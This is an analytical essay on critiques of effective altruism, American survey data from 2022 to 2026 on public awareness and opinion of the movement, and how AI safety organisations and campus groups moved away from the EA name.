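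His hundred letters don't show that effective altruists are worse than other donors, because he didn't send the same letter to a hundred people outside the movement. GiveWell also doesn't always choose for the recipients. For about ten years, until 2022, its top charities included GiveDirectly, which gives poor families cash to spend as they like. But cash for one household won't build a plant that serves a whole district, and effective altruists still have no good way to compare such a project with malaria nets.

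Kalulu also objects to the money spent on AI. He writes that longtermists won't help people who are already starving but worry about machines that do not yet threaten anyone. He is right that a dollar given to AI safety is not available for Uganda. One reply is that AI may kill people now alive, including Ugandans. That reply depends on forecasts, and he has no reason to take those on trust from people who wouldn't share his web page.

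### Wenar and Pettigrew

*The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (Wenar, 2024), published in Wired the week Bankman-Fried was sentenced, advised readers to ask any effective altruist they met "how many people they've killed". Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, argued that aid does harm as well as good and that donors are not accountable to the people it harms. He recalled asking a group of young aid workers at a dinner which charity saves the most lives. One answered, "None of them," and the others laughed. They talked about corrupt officials and clueless charity bosses, and some admitted to lying awake hoping that their projects did more good than harm.

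Pettigrew (2024), a philosopher at Bristol, replied a week later in *Leif Wenar's criticisms of effective altruism*. Schliesser summarises the exchange and thinks Pettigrew wins most of it. Pettigrew divides Wenar's case into two claims, that recommended charities have bad effects as well as good ones and that nobody can be sure which effects they will have. He holds that neither is a reason to give up on effective altruism. If a programme saves 200 people and its side effects kill ten, it still does more good than one that saves 50 and harms nobody. When new evidence shows that a charity works less well than expected, an evaluator can stop recommending it, as some have done. Pettigrew adds that most of the world's wealth is far from most of its poverty, so donors who help only where they have local knowledge would abandon the people who suffer most.

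That answers the charge that effective altruists should stop giving, but it doesn't answer two of Wenar's points, one of which is about the quality of the evidence. A LessWrong commenter on Arden (2024), *Linkpost: Leif Wenar's The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, worried that much of GiveWell's case for some charities seemed to depend on a phone call with a mid-ranking employee who made a good impression. Evidence this weak is a reason to check more carefully, which GiveWell can do without changing its principles.

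The other is about power, and Schliesser says Pettigrew overlooked it. In Wenar's view, aid from far away predictably benefits the people who make careers in it and shifts local power away from those who suffer most, even when nobody can foresee its other effects. The ten people in the example above had no say in whether the programme went ahead, and the fact that it saved 200 others does not give them one or help them find out whom to complain to.

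Wenar is less persuasive about what donors should do instead. He admires a man, Aaron, who is trying to hand over his influence to the people of an island he knows well. Pettigrew and Schliesser both object that one person's devotion to one place is not a plan for reducing poverty. A commenter on Schliesser's post thought they had misread Wenar, because his other work calls for political reform, such as ending trade in resources that dictators have in effect stolen from their people. Another commenter, Chris Armstrong, pointed out that ending trade with a country often hurts its poorest people, and complained that Wenar had ignored the research on this. Wenar would then have to weigh the good and bad effects of his own remedy, which is the kind of reasoning he distrusts in others.

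Members received the essay less warmly than they had received Srinivasan's. In *Linkpost: Leif Wenar's The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024) on the movement's forum, one reader first saw value in having the incidents collected in one article, then decided there was probably little reason to read it.

The complaint about power is stronger against AI safety funding than against malaria nets. GiveWell at least publishes its reasoning and can find out how many children died. A family can also refuse a net, but people affected by what an AI company builds had no chance to refuse the grant that helped it grow.

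## What the public knows and thinks, in surveys from 2022 to 2026

In early 2025, only 1% to 2% of American adults could explain what effective altruism was. Wenar, Gebru and Crary wrote for readers who had heard of it, or at least of FTX.

The best figures come from *Pulse*, a repeated survey of US adults by Rethink Priorities, an organisation within the effective altruism movement. Rethink Priorities surveyed 4,890 people between July and September 2024 for the first wave, and about 5,600 between February and April 2025 for the second. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, paid for the first wave. Neither organisation had an obvious reason to invent the main result, which is that hardly anyone has heard of effective altruism.

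### How to tell who has heard of it

Many people will say they have heard of anything that sounds plausible. Pulse deals with this in four steps:

1. Respondents tick the terms they have heard of in a list. It mixes real terms, such as "evidence-based medicine", with "globally neutral advocacy", which the researchers made up.
2. Those who tick "effective altruism" say whether they have at least a basic understanding of it.
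3. Those who say yes explain it briefly in their own words.
4. The researchers score the explanations. In the first wave, a trained coder and an AI model, Claude Sonnet, each scored them, and the researchers looked again wherever the two disagreed.

An explanation passes the permissive rule if it alludes, even vaguely, to some of the movement's core ideas. To pass the stringent rule, it must refer unmistakably to one of those ideas, such as doing as much good as possible through donations or a career, or to a person or scandal connected with the movement. Any explanation that passes the stringent rule also passes the permissive one. Definitions copied from the internet pass neither.

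In the second wave, 12% of adults claimed to have heard of effective altruism, and 8% claimed to have heard of "globally neutral advocacy", an invented term. Only 1–2% could explain effective altruism even roughly, which was enough to pass the permissive rule, and fewer than 1% passed the stringent one.

Subtracting the 80 from the 120 would leave 40, which is still at least double what it should be. People seem more likely to falsely recognise "effective altruism" than an invented phrase. According to *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* (2023), respondents quite often confuse it with biological ideas such as reciprocal altruism. Others infer a meaning from the two words and assume they have heard the term before.

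The test can misclassify people in both directions. Someone who read an article about the movement and forgot it will fail, while someone who guesses well or looks the term up may pass. An earlier survey, from April 2022, suggests that some people did look it up. Only 2.8% of its respondents claimed to have heard of "gastronomic realism", an obscure term from philosophy, compared with 10.4% of those who passed the stringent rule. Some of that 10.4% may really have known both terms, but excluding all of them would lower the estimates by only about a tenth, so awareness is low whether or not they are counted.

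Pulse did not ask respondents to explain what most organisations were, so its figures for them should be read with more caution. After *Pulse 2024* appeared on the movement's forum, a reader was surprised that so many respondents knew of The Humane League, an animal charity, and wondered whether they were thinking of the pop group The Human League. The researchers thought it more likely that respondents had confused the charity with the Humane Society.

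### Awareness before and after FTX

The table lists the main American surveys. YouGov, a commercial polling company, asked people whether they were familiar with effective altruism but did not ask them to explain it.

| Survey | Respondents | Claimed to know the term | Permissive | Stringent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| YouGov, November 2022 | 1,000 | 28% | – | – |
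| YouGov, October 2023 | 1,000 | 22% | – | – |
| Rethink Priorities, October 2023 | about 1,300, in two groups | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| Pulse, July–September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
| Pulse, February–April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |

Under the permissive rule, awareness of effective altruism appears to fall by about three-quarters between 2022 and 2024. It is unlikely to have fallen that far while FTX collapsed, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried and OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, so a change in survey method is a better explanation.

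In April 2022, everyone who ticked the term had to explain it, including people who had just said they didn't really know what it meant. Pulse asks only those who claim a basic understanding. Someone who had a roughly right idea but didn't claim to understand the term could therefore count as aware in 2022 but not in 2024. The researchers also changed panels and screened people more strictly. They removed more than 3,100 of the 8,034 people who started the first Pulse survey, including 317 at the last stage for repeatedly choosing fake items or failing to choose very familiar ones.

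The invented term, "globally neutral advocacy", provides a check on this explanation. In October 2023, 16% of respondents claimed to know effective altruism and just over 12% the invented term. A year later, the figures were 12% and 8%. Both fell by about four points, as would happen if fewer people were ticking terms carelessly while real awareness stayed the same.

The two Pulse waves can be compared because they used the same questions and rules, and they show no reliable change. The 2022 survey should not be used to measure a trend. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* describes the October 2023 results as roughly in line with it, but this overstates the agreement, since the permissive estimate for 2023 had a range of 1.7% to 4.4%, well below the 2022 figure of 6.7%. The surveys do support the conclusion that FTX did not make effective altruism widely known.

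YouGov's figures look very different because they count people who say they are familiar with effective altruism. In *Cryptocurrency, Charity, and Wealth* (2022), fielded a week after FTX went bankrupt, 28% said they were. By the time of Bankman-Fried's trial, YouGov (2023) put the figure at 22%. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* called that result "exceptionally unlikely to be true". If only 3% could explain the term that month, about six in seven of the people YouGov counted as familiar could not. Another group in the October 2023 survey read a definition before answering. About 15% said they knew the term, but only 5% said they knew both the term and the ideas.

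Many more people know the names in the scandals. Rethink Priorities reports that in the second Pulse wave, 20% of respondents claimed to have heard of Bankman-Fried, 16% of FTX and 62% of OpenAI. Only 1–2% claimed to have heard of MacAskill, about the same as for a person the researchers had invented. At least nine in ten of those who recognised Bankman-Fried's name therefore could not explain the philosophy he claimed to follow. More people, 6%, claimed to have heard of GiveWell, but only two respondents in the first wave named it or a similar evaluator as one they had used when donating.

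### What people who know it think of it

Among people who could explain the term in 2025, 65–70% felt positive about effective altruism and 20–28% felt negative, depending on how strictly their explanations were judged. In 2024, the results under the permissive standard were similar, at 70% positive and 22% negative, but under the stringent standard they were 51% positive and 38% negative.

These percentages come from very few people. In a comment under *Pulse 2024*, the researchers reported that 39 respondents passed the stringent rule and 34 more passed only the permissive one. At the same rates, the 2025 figures would rest on about 45 people under the stringent rule and 84 under the permissive one. If 65% of 45 people are positive, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, before accounting for respondents having volunteered for online panels. The apparent rise from 51% to at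 least 65% under the stringent rule could easily be chance.

Nine respondents in 2024 mentioned FTX in their explanations, and all nine had negative views. Combining this with the published percentages gives a rough count of the respondents who held each view.

| Respondents in 2024 | People | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the stringent rule and mentioned FTX | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Passed the stringent rule without mentioning FTX | 30 | 20 | 6 |
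| Passed only the permissive rule | 34 | 31 | 1 |

Without those nine people, the stringent group would have been about 67% positive and 20% negative. The 31 out of 34 is also striking. Those respondents gave vaguer explanations, and some had probably guessed that effective altruism means helping people effectively, which would be an odd thing to dislike.

One reader asked the researchers why they hadn't mentioned that people seem to like effective altruism less the more they know about it. The researchers replied that the two rules measure how sure they can be that someone has heard of the movement, not how much that person knows about it. Anyone who connects the movement with Bankman-Fried passes the stringent rule, even if they know nothing else, so the people who pass include those who learned of it through the scandal.

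In the second wave, Rethink Priorities compared people who had heard of FTX with people who had not. Among those who passed the stringent rule, people who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism at 4.4 on average, and people who had not rated it at 5.6. Under the permissive rule, the averages were 4.5 and 5.5. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people. An earlier round-up, *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023), had put the gap at 1.5 standard deviations, which is enormous, but the estimate was very uncertain.

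That doesn't prove that FTX changed anyone's mind. Rethink Priorities notes that some people may already have disliked the movement and welcomed FTX as a concrete example. People who remember FTX probably also read more news, including criticism of effective altruism. Researchers would have needed to survey the same people before and after November 2022 to separate these explanations.

### What other people think of a description

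At the end of the survey, people who had not heard of effective altruism read a short description of it. In the description, members look for "the most effective ways of doing good" by weighing evidence, for example by comparing how much charities achieve per dollar, and mostly support work on global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as AI. In 2025, 57% responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% responded negatively. The positive and negative shares had both been higher in 2024, at 64% and 9%, so responses had become more neutral.

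The wording surely helped. Few people object to evidence or to doing good, and the description leaves out nearly everything that critics find offensive, including that some donors' favourite charities do far less good than others, that one couple supplies much of the money, and that members pledge a tenth of their income. It does mention AI, which makes it slightly less flattering, because Americans rate AI risk well below cancer research as a cause.

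YouGov defined effective altruism even more simply, as using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources. In November 2022, 61% approved, 15% disapproved and 24% were not sure. Disapproval was about twice as high as in Pulse, perhaps because YouGov offered no neutral answer or because the poll also asked about Bankman-Fried. In October 2023, approval rose to 67% overall and reached 81% among people who said they were familiar with the idea. Most of those people probably could not have explained it, so the 81% mainly shows that the phrase appeals to people who think they recognise it.

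People who approve of a general principle may also reject its consequences. In its 2022 poll, YouGov asked whether it is ever justifiable to steal from one innocent person to improve the lives of 100 others. Nearly half (48%) said never, while 33% said always or sometimes. Effective altruists do not recommend theft, but critics said this kind of reasoning led Bankman-Fried astray.

Rethink Priorities ran something closer to a real test in 2024. Half of the Pulse respondents read an argument that average American incomes are high by world standards, so most Americans could give 10% of their income to help people in poor countries, and that doing so would be morally good. More people disagreed than agreed, and more than three times as many strongly disagreed as strongly agreed. People with high incomes disagreed too. Only Democrats, Black respondents and people aged 18 to 24 were about evenly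 split.

So most of the sample liked effective altruism as a way of choosing charities, but most also rejected a demand that follows from Singer's pond. The researchers point out that they worded the argument more forcefully than real pledge organisations do. Some respondents may also have doubted its premise, because Americans underestimate how rich they are. People with household incomes of $50,000 to $79,999 before tax thought on average that they were better off than 43% of the world's households. A family of four with $50,000 after tax is better off than 83%, according to Giving What We Can's online calculator.

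A survey that describes only effective altruism's method would miss the offence Harry Levov took at the pond story. Researchers could measure how much the wording matters by showing one group of respondents the Pulse description, a second the same description with the 10% pledge added, and a third a version that includes the main criticisms.

### Differences between groups

Views of the description varied more by party than awareness did.

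| | Who could explain the term, 2025 | Who liked the description, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Little difference | 67% of Democrats positive and 4% negative; 50% of Republicans positive and 10% negative |
| Sex | Men two to three times as likely as women | Women more positive than adults as a whole |
| Race | No reliable differences | Black and Hispanic adults more positive than adults as a whole |
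| Age | Highest at 25 to 45, lowest at 65 and over | Older people less positive |
| Education | Higher with more education, and highest among people who had attended elite universities | People with less education less positive |

Republicans were already the least positive group in 2024, at 59%, and their drop to 50% was larger than the Democrats' drop from 73% to 67%. The Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism by name can't explain the Republican drop, because they began well over a year after the second wave ended in April 2025. The surveys also can't show what Republicans who already knew of the movement thought of it, because only about 84 respondents in total were aware of it, which would leave a few dozen at most in each party group.

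If men are two to three times as likely as women to know about effective altruism, and men and women who know about it are equally likely to join, 67–75% of members should be male. The 2024 membership survey found that 68.8% of members were male. That survey was worldwide, not limited to the United States, but the figures suggest that the shortage of women may start with who hears about the movement. Men may hear about it more because they seek out the blogs and forums where people discuss it.

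In April 2022, under the permissive rule, men had seemed only about 1.3 times as likely as women to know the term (7.6% against 5.8%). Guessing could explain much of the change. If 3% of men and 1% of women really knew a term, and another 4% of each guessed well enough to pass, the permissive rule would count 7% of men and 5% of women, a ratio of 1.4. A stricter rule that excluded the guessers would give the true ratio of 3.

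The results by education fit the recruiters' focus on famous universities. But people with more education also like the description better, whereas New York University students with higher test scores were no keener on the ideas than other students there. The NYU students were all young and had all been admitted to a selective university, so their education varied much less than the public's.

### What nobody asked

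None of these surveys asked whether effective altruists seem elitist, condescending or smug. Pulse and YouGov recorded whether people felt positive or negative, but not why. *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* lists several possible influences that the surveys it covers had not tested, including that people find effective altruism "weird" and its brand "punchable". It guesses that the movement's associations with technology and with earning to give put people off more than FTX does.

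The same round-up includes surveys on American campuses from November 2022 to February 2023. Only 13 of the 233 students who had come across effective altruism mentioned FTX when asked what it meant or where they had heard of it. One reader objected that those questions would miss students who thought worse of the movement because of the scandal but didn't bring it up. He suggested asking people directly what concerns or negative opinions, if any, they had about effective altruism. That question would also let people call the movement smug without being prompted.

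A national survey of whether informed people find effective altruists smug would be expensive. Researchers would need roughly 400 informed respondents to estimate the share within about five points. In the first Pulse wave, 39 of 4,890 respondents passed the stringent rule for being informed. At that rate, researchers would have to survey about 50,000 adults. Accepting everyone who passed the permissive rule would cut the number to about 27,000, but would again include people who were guessing.

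Surveying groups in which more people know the movement would be cheaper. One reader of the round-up proposed machine-learning researchers, technology workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and academics at top universities. He suspected that people who know about effective altruism without belonging to it might dislike it much more than its members or the general public do. The round-up also mentions claims that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. These groups matter more to AI safety recruitment than a random sample of adults, but little is known about whether they find the movement elitist or smug.

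When a forum reader raised the same gap under *Pulse 2024*, the researchers said they would gladly run targeted surveys if someone funded them. They also defended surveying the general public, arguing that public opposition can block a policy that well-placed people support, and that public attitudes tend to reach those people eventually. A targeted survey is more useful to a movement trying to recruit a few hundred specialists, but public opinion matters much more to one trying to get AI laws passed.

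### The Economist's majority and the polls since September 2026

In October 2026, Singer wrote that effective altruism "enjoys majority support" among people familiar with its tenets. He linked to a 1 October article in The Economist and contrasted this support with President Trump's net approval rating of −26%.

Singer gives no pollster, sample size or date for the poll behind the claim, and it remains unidentified. Majority approval among people familiar with effective altruism would be unsurprising, since nearly every earlier survey found it. But the size of the majority depends on whether people count as familiar when they tick a box or only when they can explain the term. Approval was 81% in 2023 under YouGov's looser method and 51% in 2024 under the stricter one.

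His comparison with Trump is also unfair to Trump, because almost every American has an opinion of the president. Trump's net rating, approval minus disapproval, therefore covers nearly all adults, while the figure for effective altruism leaves out people who don't know it. If 1.5% of adults can explain the term and 70% of those like it, only about 1% of adults are informed supporters.

The article appeared on 1 October, so any poll it reported can reflect at most the first weeks of the administration's campaign. No known poll has measured public attitudes to effective altruism after September 2026. The newest detailed figures are from early 2025 and may be badly out of date.

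News coverage of FTX is the closest guide to what such a campaign might do. After two years of it, the movement was almost as obscure as before, which suggests that attacks in the news may reach fewer people than members fear. However, most of those reports were about a fraud and mentioned effective altruism in passing, whereas the administration attacks the movement by name. Republicans, who are more likely to trust the attack, already liked the description less than other people did.

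If the campaign makes effective altruism better known, the next survey could show a sharp fall in support among informed people even if no existing supporter changes their mind. At the first wave's rates, about 84 people in a survey of 5,600 would count as informed under the permissive rule, and about 59 of them would be positive. If the campaign taught another 1% of adults what effective altruism is, the survey would include about 56 more informed people. If all of them disliked it, support would fall from 70% (59 of 84) to 42% (59 of 140).

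## How AI safety groups moved away from the name, 2024 to 2026

Most Americans have never heard of effective altruism, so they have no opinion of it. Among people who know it well, including staff at AI safety organisations that the movement's money helped to build, many stopped using the name after FTX collapsed. By 2026, members of the movement were arguing about whether to rescue the name.

### "EA-adjacent"

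People who share the movement's ideas and contacts but decline the label often call themselves "EA-adjacent". hbesceli (2026), in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, says this is especially common among people who have been involved longest. hbesceli is the forum name of someone who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism from 2016 to 2021 and managed grants at the EA Infrastructure Fund from 2025 to March 2026. hbesceli knows no veterans who belong to a local group and only a handful who are active on the forum.

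hbesceli accepts the usual explanation, that the name has become a liability, but thinks many veterans also feel the community no longer reflects their values. Arden Koehler, a long-time member, replied that veterans skip the forum and the local groups but still donate, work on important problems and spend time with one another. Tristan Katz, who lives in Switzerland, said the long-time members he knows still use the name. All three are describing their own circles. The survey that Rethink Priorities ran a year after the FTX collapse is better evidence, and in it far more members had dropped the name than had stopped working on the movement's projects.

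Keeping quiet about ties to effective altruism can benefit each person but harm the group. Zachary Robinson, the Centre's head, calls this a collective action problem in *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), because people benefit from the name and leave others to defend it. He thinks the problem is easing. A colleague's April Fools' post mocking "adjacency" became one of the forum's most upvoted posts ever. One job candidate told the colleague that she had been reluctant to apply for anything that would put EA on her résumé, but the post had changed her mind. The movement's image had plainly been deterring her from jobs with EA in the title, but people can often work on AI safety without having EA on their résumé.

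Other people can also apply the word "adjacent" to someone who hasn't chosen it. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, quotes a colleague's list of 13 people influential in AI safety whom the colleague considers "at the very least EA-adjacent", including Neel Nanda, Beth Barnes and Eliezer Yudkowsky. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Everyone on the list has posted or commented on the movement's forum, but that is a loose test because it would also include people who went there to disagree.

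### Open Philanthropy's new name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In its announcement, it explained the change in practical terms, saying it had mostly advised Moskovitz and Tuna and now wanted to help many more donors. The new name refers to a number that multiplies what is next to it, and also combines "co", for working with others, with "efficient".

The funder's renaming is weak evidence of embarrassment about effective altruism, although an organisation trying to escape a bad reputation might well give a different reason in public. The old name didn't mention effective altruism either. The funder has also moved closer to the movement's oldest cause. In the *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026) for August, it announced that it was raising its 2026 allocation for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion.

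### Anthropic's distance

Anthropic is a clearer case. In 2025 its president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and found it a bit outdated. In the same article Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was not a theme there. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also now distances himself from the movement, though eNCA reports that he is considered a key figure in its early days.

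Reporters mention personal ties alongside these statements. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, and Askell was once married to MacAskill. Forlini and her co-author add that many effective altruists have gone to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The statements can be true even though the ties are real. A person can take the movement's money, marry one of its leaders and agree with it about AI without calling herself an effective altruist. Daniela Amodei's remark was about what she calls herself, and it would mislead only someone who took it to mean that the company had developed separately from the movement. The eNCA article says only that Dario Amodei distances himself from the movement, but a photo caption on the story says he "denies any link", which would be hard to defend given that he once shared a house with Karnofsky.

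Some members think Anthropic has become more central to the movement as the company's leaders have backed away from it. In a comment under hbesceli's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called Anthropic "implicitly the cultural/financial/leadership center of EA" and feared that the rest of the movement would end up recruiting for it. He relied on a claim that most of the movement's talent works there. He corrected his comment after another member, Denkenberger, pointed out that the claim covered only talent in AI safety and that Anthropic accounts for a tiny share of the jobs 80,000 Hours recommends. Anthropic's financial importance is easier to defend, because many members hoped its staff would become large donors.

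A White House memo has accused effective altruism of preferring "shrimp over families", which gives Anthropic a political reason to stay away from the movement. But Daniela Amodei spoke to Wired long before the memo. FTX is an earlier reason. Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, criticizes Anthropic in *Effective Altruism Will Be Great Again* (March 2026), recalling that FTX displayed its altruism proudly whereas Anthropic "hems and haws". Because FTX had embraced the movement publicly, however, its fraud became the movement's scandal too, so effective altruists might be safer if the next rich company they are close to doesn't publicize the connection.

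Other people avoid effective altruism because of its ties to Anthropic. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future. He wants "humanists" to lead instead. A campaigner who agreed with him would drop the name even if they didn't think effective altruists were smug.

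### The shift on campuses

In October 2025 MacAskill wrote that AI safety groups were "often displacing" effective altruism groups at universities. He gave no numbers, but the University of Pennsylvania fits his description. 34th Street Magazine reports that by 2024 all the organisers of its effective altruism club had graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety". Hazem Hassan joined the club's online chat as a new student and found nobody there. He revived the club, became its president, and is now considering a career in AI safety. The group at Stanford, one of the movement's priority campuses, also needed reviving in 2025, according to Robinson.

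The Centre for Effective Altruism helped create the competition. According to a post excerpted on the forum page *ChristianKleineidam's quick takes*, the organisation Kairos began inside the Centre and now handles most support for university AI safety groups. MacAskill says MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and similar fellowships are growing at a "prodigious pace".

Effective altruism groups recovered somewhat in 2025, at least where the Centre helped them. At the universities in its pilot programme, which get the closest attention, attendance at introductory events rose from 205 to 638, and more than twice as many students finished the introductory fellowship. Groups in its larger support programme drew about 1,500 newcomers, up from 1,000, but their fellowship graduates rose only from about 650 to 700. The groups it mentored in 2022, which were mostly new, produced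 about as many graduates, though the two sets of groups may differ.

These figures don't show how many students chose an AI safety group instead, so MacAskill's "often" remains an informed insider's impression. Measuring displacement would require counting members of both kinds of group on the same campuses over several years.

### Did the image cause the shift?

Few of the New York University students in Caviola's 2022 survey could explain the term "effective altruism". The movement's image can't attract students to an AI safety group, or put them off one, if they have never heard of the movement. The image is more likely to influence organisers, who know the name and choose what to put on their posters.

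Organisers were already recruiting directly for AI safety before effective altruism's image got much worse. In the summer of 2022, months before FTX failed, the Atlas Fellowship chose 100 teenagers from over 4,000 applicants and brought them to a former sorority house in Berkeley. It offered scholarships of up to $50,000. The money came from Open Philanthropy and FTX's fund. Researchers came in to talk about AI risk, and one fellow, Evan Osgood, left convinced that the problem was serious. He now does AI safety research at Pennsylvania.

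AI safety can also offer pay, excitement and status that effective altruism could not. MacAskill estimates that a new technical safety researcher at some employers can start on around $1 million a year, including shares, in an exciting and high-status job. In 2021 the Centre was offering inexperienced campus organisers less than a tenth of that. A student could prefer the safety job for these reasons without thinking effective altruists are snobs.

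Reardon thinks that effective altruism was already becoming more professional when FTX collapsed, and that its leaders were already coming to agree that AI mattered most. An AI safety organisation that needs someone to balance its books has no reason to take that person through the drowning-child thought experiment, the pledge to give away 10% of their income and the case for veganism. In his account, this neutral, professional style had been an experiment, but it became "the only lifeboat in a storm" after FTX's collapse sped up both trends.

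Nobody can tell from the dates alone how much to blame on FTX, because ChatGPT came out within weeks of the bankruptcy. Organisers could get better evidence by advertising the same AI safety course on similar campuses, mentioning the effective altruism club on half the posters, and comparing the applications. If the image puts recruits off, the posters that mention the club should attract fewer applicants, particularly among students who already know the name.

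Without such a test, the field's own money, jobs and news coverage look like the main cause of the shift. Effective altruism's image probably made organisers quicker to choose a neutral name, but a neutral name doesn't protect a group from the older complaints. Samuel Ratnam, another Atlas fellow, later attended the Non-Trivial Fellowship, which Coefficient Giving also funds and which didn't have effective altruism in its name. He told 34th Street Magazine that its worksheets seemed to "indoctrinate you into an ideology", and that he tried to do the same to others when he went back to help run the programme. His account sounds a lot like the charge of cultishness.

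Some members worry that recruiting this way could draw AI safety organisations away from their original purpose. An organisation may soften its message to attract experts who care about other things, and those experts then influence what it works on. The staff most worried about extinction leave, and by the time the organisation has the influence it wanted, nobody there wants to use it for that purpose. Reardon complains that many people in the field already can't explain its central worry very well.

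### The Centre's plan for the name

The Centre for Effective Altruism could have changed its own name. According to its strategy for 2025 and 2026, the board was open to other directions when it was looking for a new chief executive. Robinson, who got the job, chose to keep the name and the mixture of causes rather than turn the Centre into an AI organisation. He wrote that by failing to defend itself, the movement had "let critics define us". He planned to get the movement growing again, repair its brand and find more donors so that it would depend less on one funder. He was somewhat reassured that the public knew little about the movement, because this meant opinions of it were not yet "set in stone".

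The Centre for Effective Altruism aimed to increase the number of people at each level of involvement by 7.5–10% in 2025, and reported increases of 20–25%. The table gives some of its figures, with growth calculated from the counts.

| People counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visitors who viewed at least three pages | 31,000 | 40,208 | 30% |
| Forum users who logged in | 11,318 | 11,419 | 1% |
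| Forum users who read at least 20 posts and wrote something | 1,809 | 1,798 | −1% |
| Attendees at virtual events | 1,230 | 2,630 | 114% |
| Attendees at EAGx and similar conferences | 2,866 | 3,238 | 13% |
| Attendees at EA Global | 2,294 | 2,943 | 28% |
| Introductory fellowship graduates, pilot universities | 113 | 235 | 108% |
| Highly engaged members, pilot universities | 36 | 84 | 133% |

Some of the Centre's published percentages are too high. It gives 209% and 233% for the last two rows, apparently because it divided the new count by the old one without subtracting the original 100%. Its 20% figure for the EAGx conferences is also too high. The overall growth is real, but it started from a low point. EA Global had about 1.25 attendances per person in 2024. At that rate, 2,943 people would mean roughly 3,700 attendances in 2025, below the 3,900 to 4,500 of 2022.

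The figures are weaker evidence about reputation than the Centre hoped. Part of the decline after FTX came from the Centre's own cuts and its decision not to pursue growth. Part of the recovery in 2025 came from renewed effort. The Centre ran nine of its small EA Summits instead of three, sent more emails about EA Global and relaunched its website. A better website can lead the same visitors to open a third page even if their opinion of effective altruism hasn't changed. Still, overall spending rose by only 0.4% on a like-for-like basis, and more emails would not have filled the conferences if the name had been truly toxic.

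Jessica McCurdy, who led the effort to grow, writes in *Growing requires growth* (2026), a post announcing her departure, that she used so much of the groups team's time on the growth plan that "the Groups team suffered". Student groups lost some of the Centre's attention just as AI safety groups were competing with them for organisers.

Robinson admits that work on the brand has gone less well and has "not yet translated into impactful outcomes" outside the community. The Centre began 2025 with one full-time communications employee and hoped to have seven by the end of the year, but it hired five people, lost three and ended with three. He attributes the shortfall partly to the damaged brand, which makes some candidates nervous about the job, and partly to the small pool of suitable candidates and the demands of building a new team.

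The Centre set a growth target of 10–15% for 2026, above its 2025 target but below the growth it had achieved. It wanted time to improve its programmes before expanding faster in 2027. In November Robinson told AFP, "We're on an up right now," citing attendance at EA Global in New York that October.

### A problem of trust

hbesceli thinks the Centre is trying to solve the wrong problem. Its strategy treats FTX mainly as damage to the brand, as though the scandal had happened *to* effective altruism. But Bankman-Fried rose within the movement, whose leaders supported and celebrated him, and people lost trust in them partly for good reason. Better publicity can correct a misunderstanding. To win back trust, hbesceli argues, the movement would have to look at its governance, its openness and how it holds its leaders to account.

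Two other cases support the distinction. Jacobin reports that Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, recently hired Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm and was also convicted of fraud. The hire caused an uproar, and the Centre could not answer the objections with advertising. 34th Street Magazine describes a teenager, whom it calls Alice, who won one of 100 places at the Atlas Fellowship from among thousands of applicants. An instructor there took her aside to argue that biology might explain why men do better in the movement. She was in tears by the end, and she later limited her contact with effective altruists because of how people at the fellowship had treated her.

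hbesceli's other main objection is to the recruitment funnel, which ends where recruiters have already decided people should go. From 2018 to 2021 hbesceli ran the Centre's grants to local groups and judged them largely by how many members had moved into promising jobs. The same organisers often gave members career advice, so they could lose their funding if a member reached the "wrong" conclusion. hbesceli now calls this a mistake and compares it to a university careers adviser whose job depends on students choosing particular professions.

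McCurdy answered for the Centre before she left. She agreed that it matters whether effective altruists keep asking how to do the most good, but wrote that "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone". She said every measure has flaws and asked for evidence of places where the Centre's work was harming the community. Katz went further and said he saw nothing wrong with steering people into AI safety. He compared organisers to science teachers, who explain how a cell works and still encourage students to question things. When another member asked whether effective altruists should be as confident as a biology teacher, Katz conceded that economics or conservation biology might be a better comparison.

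That concession helps hbesceli's argument, because the case for AI safety rests on forecasts that informed people dispute. hbesceli's larger claim, that the movement is "dying", has less support. It rests mostly on personal impressions and a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70% called effective altruism an ideology. One reader pointed out that satisfaction had stayed stable in the 2024 membership survey, though it was lower among older members. Another replied that the survey couldn't show the effects of the Centre's growth strategy, which came later. The Centre's figures partly support hbesceli, since conferences and courses grew in 2025 while the number of people arguing on the forum did not.

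hbesceli says that recruiters who mainly want people to work on AI safety would be more honest if they recruited for it openly. So effective altruism would have had a reason to let AI safety groups separate from it even if the movement had been well liked.

### What to do with the name

MacAskill and Reardon both want the movement to be bolder, for different reasons. MacAskill thinks that after FTX its leaders picked up a "PR mentality", asking what would help the brand instead of which ideas were true and important. He thinks this didn't even help the brand, and left people believing the movement was finished. He argues that effective altruism will be controversial whatever it does, so it has less to lose by speaking plainly.

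Even with less to lose, effective altruism could still be hurt by controversy, and eleven months later the Trump administration showed how much worse that controversy could get. MacAskill's more practical idea is to give effective altruists work that AI safety's own recruiters neglect, such as the welfare of AI systems and the danger that AI will help a few people seize power. He suggests devoting perhaps 30% of what new members study to such subjects, so that campus groups can offer something that AI safety groups on the same campus do not.

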